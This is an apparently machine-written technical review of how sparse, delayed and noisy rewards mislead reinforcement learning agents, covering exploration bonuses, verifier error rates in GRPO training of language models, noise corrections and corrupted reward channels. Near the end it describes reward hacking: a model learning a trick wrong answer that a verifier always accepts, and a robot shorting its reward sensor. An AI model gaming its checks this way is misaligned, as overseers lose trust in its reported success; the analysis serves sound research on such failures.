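# Misleading extrinsic rewards in sparse-feedback reinforcement learning, and whether intrinsic rewards stabilise learning

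## How rewards drive learning, and the ways they can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. An extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent and expresses the task, such as a game score or a pass from a program that checks answers. Such rewards are convenient because designers only have to score the outcome, not specify how to reach it. But many of them are zero on almost every step (sparse), arrive long after the actions that caused them (delayed), or contain errors (noisy), and an agent that learns from such a reward can change its behaviour for the worse. One proposed remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for example from how unfamiliar its situation is or how much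 it has just learned. Researchers hope this will make learning steadier and require less data, but an intrinsic reward can also mislead an agent.

### Agent, policy and return

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, uses the example of a column of five cells. The agent can move up or down from the three middle cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, so the best policy is to move down from all three middle cells.

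The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from cell 1 collects its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.81. The return is 0.9 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3. The designer chooses γ, and extreme values cause problems. At γ = 0, only the last step has any value. At γ = 1, moving up from cell 2 is worth as much as moving down, since the agent can turn round later and collect the same reward.

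The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a there. Both depend on the policy. For example, an agent that moves up or down at random from cell 1 reaches the goal in only one episode in four, and its expected return is about 0.17, well below 0.81.

### Three ways to learn from reward

The simplest method is Monte Carlo estimation: finish the episode, add up the return, and move the estimate some way towards it.

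V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [G_t − V(s_t)]

Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. The target G_t has no bias, because its average is by definition the value the agent is estimating, but it has high variance. For the random walker in cell 1, three returns out of four are 0 and most of the rest are 0.81 or 0.66, so almost none are close to the true value of 0.17.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end of the episode. It uses one real reward and fills in the rest with the current estimate for the next state:

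V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + η [r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

The target includes randomness from only one step, so its variance is low. The bias comes from V(s_{t+1}), which is an estimate and usually a poor one early in training. Murphy traces this in the column with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that uses the estimated value of the best next action. All estimates start at zero. After the first episode that reaches the goal, only the move down from cell 3 has a nonzero value, 1. The second episode raises the value of the move down from cell 2 to 0.9, and the third raises the value from cell 1 to 0.81. Until then, the estimate for the correct move from cell 1 is wrong because it is still zero. In a column with a hundred middle cells, an agent that walked straight down every time would need a hundred episodes to update the estimate for the top one.

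Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the classic algorithm, REINFORCE, updates them after each episode by

θ ← θ + η Σ_k γ^(k−1) G_k ∇_θ log π_θ(a_k|s_k)

The gradient term is the direction in which θ must move to make action a_k more likely, so the update makes every action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. With real returns, this update is unbiased but very noisy, as the column shows. Suppose a random walker starts in cell 1, bounces between cells 1 and 2 twice, and then heads down to the goal, taking seven moves in all. With a single reward at the end, γ^(k−1) G_k is 0.53 for every move. Because the walker moved up from cell 2 twice and down from it only once, the update makes moving up from cell 2 more likely, even though the episode succeeded and the reward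 was accurate.

A common fix is to subtract a baseline, usually the estimated value of the state, from each return. This reduces the variance without adding bias. If the baseline for cell 2 is the random walker's true value there, 0.38, the net push in the wrong direction falls from 0.53 to 0.14. Actor-critic methods replace the return with a temporal-difference estimate, which reduces the variance further but introduces bias. Many modern algorithms have a parameter, λ, that controls this trade-off, with a larger λ giving less bias and more variance.

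Training can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to the reward, so instability alone does not show that a reward is misleading. Murphy describes a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is also zero. The value function is linear and could represent these values exactly, but temporal-difference learning sends its weights to infinity when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. This happens because the method combines three things: approximating values instead of storing them in a table, learning from its own estimates, and learning from another policy's actions.

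### Three ways a reward misleads

The seven-move walk is a case of sampling error. The reward is right on average, but single samples of it push the agent the wrong way. Random noise in the reward has the same effect. More data fixes sampling error if the learner averages over it. Q-learning instead takes the maximum over a set of noisy estimates, which tends to be too high even if each estimate is right on average. In Murphy's illustration, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which also gives 0 but leads to a state with many further actions. Each of those gives a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going left is a mistake. But if there are ten such actions and the agent has tried each of them once, the highest reward it has seen will be about 1.4 on average, so it may well go left. The usual remedy is double Q-learning, which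 picks the action with one set of estimates and scores it with another.

A reward can also be wrong on average, which is worse because more data reinforces the error. This can happen if a faulty sensor in the column registers 60% of arrivals at the goal but also fires on 50% of arrivals at the top. The sensor is still more likely to fire at the goal than at the top, and the difference between these rates, called Youden's index, is important in the theory of noisy rewards. But from cell 1 the top is one move away, with an expected reward of 0.5, while the goal is three moves away, with an expected return of 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49. The best policy under the measured reward is therefore to leave by the top. Without discounting, the sensor would do no harm here, because the expected return from the goal would be 0.6.

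Early misdirection is the subtlest of the three. The reward is accurate, and an agent with enough experience would learn the best policy, but its early experience favours a worse one. Suppose leaving the column at the top earns a genuine reward of 0.1. The best move from cell 1 is still down (0.81 against 0.1), but an untrained agent finds the small reward much sooner than the goal. Once it values moving up from cell 1 at 0.1, it comes to value moving up from cell 2 at 0.09, and so on down the column, while its estimates for moves towards the goal are still zero. If its estimates favour moving up from all three cells, and it follows them 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random, as is standard, then only about one in 7,000 episodes starting in cell 1 reaches the goal. In theory, Q-learning with a table recovers as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but in practice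 training may end first.

Noisy rewards fall under the first heading or the second, depending on whether the errors cancel. Delay doesn't change the average, but it affects learning in ways that depend on the method. Monte Carlo and policy-gradient methods suffer more sampling error because each return is credited to more irrelevant actions. Temporal-difference methods stay biased for longer because value estimates must propagate back through more steps. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe two parts of this credit assignment problem: a late reward only weakly affects the states far before it, and the agent must work out which action in the sequence was decisive.

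Most of the time, sparse rewards do not mislead, because an episode that earns zero leaves REINFORCE's parameters unchanged. In the column with about a hundred middle cells, a random walker starting from the top cell would succeed about once every hundred episodes. Learning goes wrong when one of those rare successes involves a lot of luck, or when a small, nearby reward, such as the consolation prize, provides the feedback between successes.

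These problems are separate from rewarding the wrong goal. Murphy treats that problem, reward hacking, under its own heading and introduces sparse reward as a difficulty that remains "even if the reward function is correct". If the designers wanted the agent at the top of the column but wrote a reward for reaching the bottom, the agent would learn the wrong behaviour quickly and smoothly. Reward hacking is close to systematic error, because the agent receives only numbers and cannot tell a bad sensor from a bad specification. However, a bad sensor needs better measurement, while a bad specification needs a different reward function. Better exploration fixes neither and might help the agent find a loophole in the reward sooner.

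### Adding an intrinsic reward

Aubret and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology, in which a student who does homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated and one who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. They define the terms more precisely for artificial agents. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, whatever the agent has experienced before. An intrinsic reward depends on how new information compares with old, and not on what the information means for any task. The same action can therefore earn a high intrinsic reward today and none next week. This change is intended, but it means that the agent is learning to maximise a reward that keeps changing.

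The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

r = r_ext + β r_int

The weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. An intrinsic reward used this way is called an exploration bonus. Latyshev and Panov (2023) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that mixing the two rewards biases the original problem, whose solution depends on r_ext alone. The remedy therefore introduces a systematic error, in the sense used above, and its effect on learning depends largely on whether it fades.

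The oldest family of bonuses counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, then

r_int = 1/√N(s)

A count-based bonus adds β/√N(s) to the reward for entering state s, where N(s) is the number of visits to s (some versions use β/N(s)). In the column with the consolation prize, take β = 0.5. The 25th visit to the top end gives 0.1 + 0.5/5 = 0.2, while a fourth visit to cell 2 gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the immediate reward now favours moving down, as the agent needs to. With β = 5, the same bonus misleads the agent. After a hundred visits to each cell, entering the goal gives 1.5 and ends the episode, but shuttling between cells 2 and 3 gives about 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of nearly 5. The agent collects more reward by never finishing, and this remains true until each cell has had about 2,000 visits.

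Counting fails when no state ever repeats exactly, as with camera images. Some methods then estimate how common similar states have been. Others train a model q to predict the next state s′ and pay the agent for the model's errors:

r_int = −log q(s′|s,a)

This surprise is large where the model is poor, so the agent goes where it has something to learn, but it is also large where outcomes are random and there is nothing to learn. If a lamp in the column switches on or off at random on every step, even a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of one half, and the bonus stays at log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.5, an agent that never leaves the column collects a discounted total of about 3.5, against 1.35 for stepping into the goal. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. The bonus does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks with more of it,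 from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains.

Several methods avoid rewarding the agent for watching the lamp. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, as Murphy describes it, first learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, and measures prediction error only in the features that help with this. The agent's moves have no effect on the lamp, so the features can leave it out. Latyshev and Panov also list the option of training several models and rewarding the agent when their predictions differ. Once all the models have learned that the lamp is random, their predictions about it no longer differ.

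Random network distillation drops the prediction of the future altogether. It takes a neural network f with fixed random weights θ₀, trains a second set of weights θ̂ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits, and pays for the remaining error:

r_int = ‖f(s; θ̂) − f(s; θ₀)‖²

The prediction error is small for states similar to those the agent has already seen, so the bonus works as a rough visit count for images. The target for a given state never changes, so a lamp with two settings soon stops producing a bonus. A screen that kept showing entirely new pictures could still keep the agent watching.

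Information gain goes at the difficulty directly. It is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its environment from one more observation, so the agent earns a reward for what it learns and none for mere surprise. The lamp pays until the agent knows that the odds are even, and then it stops. The mathematics of how to compute this, and what it guarantees, is a subject of its own. (Murphy also describes a second branch of intrinsic motivation, in which the agent sets itself goals and earns a reward for mastering them.)

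### Measuring stability and sample efficiency

A claim that a bonus "stabilises" learning can refer to any of several measures. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes a set of them. Within a single training run, it measures the spread of the changes in score from one evaluation to the next, inside a sliding window. It uses changes instead of raw scores so that steady improvement does not count as instability. It also measures the worst drops, both between neighbouring evaluations and from the highest score so far. Across runs that differ in a factor such as the random seed, it measures the spread of scores and the average score of the worst runs. It measures spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because training scores often cluster at two levels (runs whose scores have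 risen sharply and runs whose scores have not) and a standard deviation describes such data badly.

These measures can disagree with each other and with the score. Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Later papers use different measures. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) deliberately looks only at stability within each run, not agreement between seeds. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses spread across time and across runs to compare reward functions. A claim of "more stable training" could refer to any of these measures, so it is worth checking which.

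When rewards are sparse, an agent that never finds the goal can look perfectly stable. An agent that always moves up in the original column scores 0 in every episode of every run. If an exploration bonus allows five runs out of ten to find the goal, the interquartile range across runs rises from 0 to 1. By that measure the bonus has made training much less stable, although nobody would prefer the agent without it. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing by the range of performance, but that does not help in a comparison with an agent whose range is zero. The score therefore has to appear next to the spread. The choice of average also matters. Murphy passes on a recommendation to report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results. That is sensible for comparing typical performance, but it can hide a run that collapsed.

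Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. Researchers either count the steps needed to reach a fixed score or fix the number of steps and compare scores. Murphy reports that, by the first method, the Agent57 system needed 80 billion frames to beat human players on all 57 games of an Atari suite, and a successor called MEME needed 200 million.

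Efficiency and stability can conflict. In the column, a learning rate of 1 moves the correct values to the top in three successful episodes, but it also sets each estimate to the latest sample, so any noise in the reward directly affects the agent's behaviour. At η = 0.1 the noise averages out, but the first success raises the estimate for cell 3 only to 0.1. If a study reports only efficiency or only stability, readers can't tell whether the other got worse.

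The best-known test of the second kind, Atari-100k, compares scores after 100,000 steps. Its 26 games were chosen in 2019 because existing algorithms could already solve them without a learned model of the environment. This excluded games that demand more exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so a good result on Atari-100k is weak evidence about the sparse-reward problems that intrinsic rewards are meant to solve.

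## Mathematical results on noisy rewards

Reward noise does the least harm when its errors average to zero. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions whose true rewards differ by 0.1, and each observed reward includes random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After trying each action n times, the agent compares their average rewards. The noise in each average has standard deviation 1/√n, so the noise in the difference between them has standard deviation √(2/n). For n = 200 that is 0.1, the same as the true difference. The worse action looks better when the noise favours it by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time.

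The error rate falls slowly with more tries, to about 2% after 800 tries of each action. Halving the true difference would quadruple the number of tries needed for the same reliability. The agent also has to keep trying both actions, because if it drops the one that looks worse after 200 tries, it stays wrong in 16% of cases. An exploration bonus can help by drawing the agent back to the action it has neglected, though a bonus that the agent computes itself can also be noisy.

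A reward that only marks answers right or wrong is a harder case because its errors cannot cancel out for any single answer. An error can only lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one.

### Youden's index and the learning equation

Language models learn much of their mathematics and programming from rewards of this kind. A verifier, which is a program or another model, gives each answer a 1 or a 0. Let δFN be its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects, and δFP its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − δFN on average and a wrong one earns δFP. The difference is Youden's index:

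J = 1 − δFN − δFP

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts answers at random has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how J affects training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting value, called the advantage, replaces the return in the REINFORCE update.

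Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. The average reward is q = 1 − δFN − Jp. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

The next step is to turn this gap into a change in p. Suppose a single number z controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaged over right and wrong answers, the policy-gradient update moves z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the learning equation:

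dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every term on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, the rewards don't indicate which answers are right, and p only drifts at random because real groups are finite. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model gets worse with further training. However, if the model never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 even with a perfect verifier, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

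A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. For a question the model gets wrong half the time, σ is 0.498, almost the same as the 0.5 of a perfect verifier. Learning therefore runs at half speed, which is why Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 requires roughly twice the training.

That estimate only holds for questions of middling difficulty. According to the equation, bringing p from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 2.3 times as much training with a noisy verifier as with a perfect one, and bringing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes more than five times as much. The gap grows because of the division by σ. When nearly all answers are right, a perfect verifier's rewards have almost no spread, so dividing by σ magnifies the small remaining signal. A verifier that rejects a fifth of right answers keeps σ near 0.4, so the magnification disappears. Rad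 and colleagues show that the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t with false negatives and 1/t² without them.

If the verifier rejects 50% of right answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1. At p = 0.5 the model then moves in the wrong direction at a tenth of the normal speed, and no amount of extra training will reverse this.

The full mathematical model allows for several correct and several incorrect ways of answering. J still determines the direction of learning, but the speed also depends on how concentrated the answers are. A policy whose mistakes are spread over many wrong answers unlearns them more slowly. Among the correct methods, the one that was most likely at the start gradually displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier.

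### The test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen-2.5-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

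| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at the boundary the theory predicts. The other half of the claim, that noise affects the speed of learning but not its final result, remains open because the runs stopped while the noisy settings were still behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would have done.

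The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the learning equation predicts. For any given question, the equation makes movement at J = −0.1 at least about three times slower than at J = 0.3. Yet accuracy fell by more than 12 points at J = −0.1 and rose by only 2 or 3 at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers. The training software gives zero to any answer that exceeds the length limit, which would add false negatives and push J down further. If so, the error rates changed during training, although the experiment assumed they were fixed.

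At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with the 1/t and 1/t² results, but those imply the opposite, since the faster rate applies to the verifier with no false negatives. The spread of rewards early in training is a better explanation. When 87% of answers are wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is 0.19 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives. In large groups, learning should therefore be about twice as fast at the start with only false negatives.

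A smaller experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) had a similar result. Accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks by 1.6 points, while rejecting 10% of right answers lowered it by 0.6, although J is 0.9 in both cases. The paper also analyses a bonus for variety among the answers that the verifier accepts. With a noisy verifier, J scales down the intended bonus, and δFP adds a second bonus for variety among all answers, including wrong ones. A verifier's mistakes therefore also distort an intrinsic reward that relies on it.

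### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic removes the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method from supervised learning. For rewards of 0 and 1, it replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − δFP)/J

With δFN = 0.2 and δFP = 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail. On average, a right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, which are the true rewards.

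The correction matters most in tasks with many steps. Suppose the goal sensor in the five-cell column has these error rates, so that it fires on 30% of the moves that do not reach the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never leaves the column collects a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 on average, while stepping into the goal yields an average of 0.8, so the best policy under the measured reward is to wander for ever. After the correction, wandering is worth 0 on average and stepping into the goal is worth 1. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the best policy.

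Correcting the rewards increases their variance. Subtracting δFP leaves their spread unchanged, but dividing by J widens it by a factor of 1/J. At J = 0.5, the distance between a pass and a fail doubles from 1 to 2. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/J², which is four in this case. This matches the example of the two noisy actions at the start, where halving the difference between good and bad quadruples the number of tries. The bound is compatible with the "roughly twice" of the learning equation, because the equation describes average movement in very large groups, where sampling error has disappeared, while the bound applies to the number of samples needed to average that error out.

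The error rates are rarely known in practice, and the pass rate alone is not enough to determine them. A pass rate of 55% could come from a model that is right half the time under this verifier or from one that is right 55% of the time under a perfect verifier. Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by observing the reward for the same state and action repeatedly. This works only if the true reward stays the same and the errors vary between observations. A program that compares an answer with a key gives the same result every time, so repeating the check cannot expose its errors.

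Wang and colleagues tested the correction on five Atari games. It raised the average score of a standard policy-gradient algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some settings the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, and they conjecture that the leftover noise acted as extra exploration.

### Why GRPO needs a different correction

GRPO cancels this correction completely. Consider a group of four answers, of which two pass. The raw rewards have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The corrected rewards, 1.4 and −0.6, have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Subtracting the mean removes any constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. (With a negative J the correction would reverse the signs, which is useful if anyone knows that the verifier is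 worse than chance.)

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore change the divisor as well. They estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the part due to the verifier's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. With half the answers right and the same error rates, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99, of which 0.74 comes from the errors. Subtracting this leaves 0.25, so the divisor falls from about 1 to 0.5 and the advantages double.

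They also consider Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For this variant, the linear correction is enough, and it multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

Both versions make the model take larger steps in the direction it was already going, but neither can identify which individual verdicts were wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, likewise describe a different noise correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

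El Mansouri and colleagues report that the correction improved results in nearly all their tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B with Dr. GRPO, using rewards that accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of right ones. The correction raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. With lighter noise (10% and 20%), it raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 59.8% to 71.0%. This is well above the 65.7% reached with clean rewards, so the correction must have done more than undo the noise. They suggest that it acts as a regulariser, but larger steps are another possible explanation.

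They also used existing reward models as verifiers and estimated the error rates from a held-out fifth of the data. They created wrong answers for this estimate by altering the numbers in correct ones, which may be easier to spot than a language model's own mistakes. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%.

One comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues shows how much results can vary by chance. By their own argument, the linear correction alone should change nothing under GRPO. But with one of the reward models, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without any correction and 72.8% with the linear one. This gap of 3.7 points therefore reflects chance variation, although they read it as evidence that the linear correction is harmful on its own. The full correction reached 79.1%, which is 2.7 points more than with no correction and a smaller difference than that gap.

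### Slower learning or a worse end point

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise leads GRPO to a strictly worse end point, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise only slows learning. Both results are correct, and they differ because of one assumption.

Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, multiplied by a weight κ. El Mansouri and colleagues keep κ fixed and above zero, so training settles where the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty. Noise weakens only the effect of the reward. Rad and colleagues derive their main result with no penalty and also set it to zero in their experiment. Without a penalty, even a weakened reward signal eventually moves the model to the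 behaviour that the reward favours.

El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for the end point shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of right answers and s₀ its value in the original model. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, training settles where

s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) · e^(−J/(κσ)))

If the original model gets a question right 20% of the time and κ = 1, training with a perfect verifier raises this to 68%, while training with the J = 0.5 verifier raises it to 40%. With κ = 0.1, both raise it above 99.9%. The permanent loss can be large or negligible depending on κ. If a run with a small κ finishes below its clean counterpart, the more likely reason is that it stopped too early.

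Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their own equation. They also find that the penalty helps when J is negative because it stops p from reaching 1, although the model still ends up worse than it began.

This also explains how the correction for Dr. GRPO can move the end point. Multiplying the reward term by 1/J has the same effect as multiplying κ by J and raising the learning rate to match, so someone who knew J could change those two settings instead. At J = 0.5, the correction halves the penalty relative to the reward.

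In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also find that, across the literature, random errors mostly slow learning but lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. They urge caution about El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, because the main runs left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so part of the damage may come from the set-up.

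### When nothing is known about the errors

All these results assume that errors occur at random, at fixed rates. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* what an agent can learn if it knows nothing about how the observed reward relates to the true one. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. This function can differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

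"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Its main theorem is that, without any assumption about the corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with another that has the opposite true rewards but looks the same to the agent. Suppose an agent can stay in state A, where it observes a reward of 1, or state B, where it observes 0. In one world the observed rewards are correct. In the other the true rewards are reversed, and the corruption reverses them again, so the agent observes the same rewards. Whatever it does, at each step it earns a true reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it gets t/2 or less in at least one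 of them, while the best policy for that world gets t.

The theorem covers every policy, including those that use an intrinsic reward. An agent computes its intrinsic reward from its own observations, which are identical in the two worlds. A curious robot might reach the shower sooner or leave it sooner, but it still cannot tell whether the reading there is genuine.

Everitt and colleagues make the plausible assumptions that few states are corrupt, the agent can move freely and high true rewards are common. Even so, they construct sets of worlds in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 on every step for ever. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can lose just as much. This happens because the agent sees a state's reward only while it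 is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against.

Learning becomes possible when the agent can get information about a state from elsewhere, for example from a human who reviews a recording of it. If at most k states give corrupt information, the agent needs reports on each state from more than 2k states, or from a single state known to be safe. With k = 1, three reports are enough because at least two are true, so the majority is right. Under these conditions the agent learns the true reward function in finite expected time.

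Wang and colleagues point out that their positive result does not contradict this theorem, because they assume that the same random error rates apply everywhere. Once those rates are known, this assumption rules out the mirror worlds. How well the result applies to a real verifier depends on how closely the verifier's errors match the assumption.

### Errors that depend on the question or the answer

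A verifier can have a high average J over a training set and still be worse than chance on some questions. For example, if J is 0.9 on 80% of questions and −0.3 on the rest, the average is 0.66. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so the learning equation applies to each question separately. Without a KL penalty, the model would end up right on the first 80% and wrong on the other 20%, so the verifier's errors would lower final accuracy rather than only slow learning. A wrong answer key is an extreme case, because the verifier then rejects every right answer to that question. The equation ignores that a real model uses the same weights for all questions. What the model learns on one question therefore affects the others, which could reduce the damage or spread it.

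Real error rates vary this much. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that wrongly rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. On the hardest quarter, J turns negative if the verifier accepts more than 51% of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the same verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. J measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to J at the end of training.

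Verifier errors on the same question also tend to occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group. At that correlation, eight answers average out errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of each question, which Xin did not separate out. The effect on training depends on how the errors are distributed within a group. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whereas a single wrong verdict in a group with both accepted and rejected answers pushes the model in the wrong direction.

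The most serious omission is that a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and all wrong ones, except for a trick answer that it always accepts. If the trick answer makes up 2% of wrong answers at the start, J is 0.78 and the learning equation predicts steady progress. But the trick answer always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.8 on average, so the policy that maximises the measured reward always gives the trick answer. Every wrong answer then passes, and J falls to −0.2.

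Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can lead to worse results. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with two verifiers that also accepted near misses. One accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one. The other accepted them on one side only, so it made strictly fewer errors at the start. It still led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

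## Mathematical results on rare and delayed rewards

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid called DeepSea to show how common exploration methods fail. DeepSea is the standard example of early misdirection, in which an accurate reward at first favours the wrong behaviour.

### The DeepSea grid

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of standard tests, includes a version of the problem on a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each step takes it down one row and one column left or right (at the left edge, a left move takes it straight down). Each move right costs 0.01/N, a move left costs nothing, and moving right from the bottom right corner earns an extra +1. The agent can earn this reward only by moving right at every step, for a return of 0.99. All other episodes return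 zero or slightly less. In the original version of the problem, the corner holds either treasure or a bomb. In both versions, the action that moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell but stays fixed between episodes, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

An agent that picks between two moves at random, with equal probability, makes N right moves in a row with probability 1/2^N. For N = 10, this happens once in 1,024 episodes on average, and for N = 30, about once in a billion.

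Until the agent finds the treasure, it wrongly learns to prefer moving left. For example, when N = 10, each move right gives a reward of −0.001. If a Q-learning agent's estimates all start at zero, its estimate for moving right from a cell drops below zero the first time it makes that move, while its estimate for moving left stays at zero. No later update reverses this order until the agent finds the treasure. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Space-sampled Value Decay* that moving left therefore looks optimal everywhere.

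Suppose the agent follows its estimates 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Once it has tried moving right in every cell on the diagonal, it moves right with a probability of 0.05 per step. Its chance of finding the treasure falls to 1 in 20^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion, per episode, compared with 1 in 1,024 for an agent that has learned nothing. Osband and colleagues estimate that agents that add random actions to their estimates need around 2^N episodes to learn, but this agent would take longer. Without the move penalties, its estimates would all stay at zero and it would keep its 1 in 1,024 chance.

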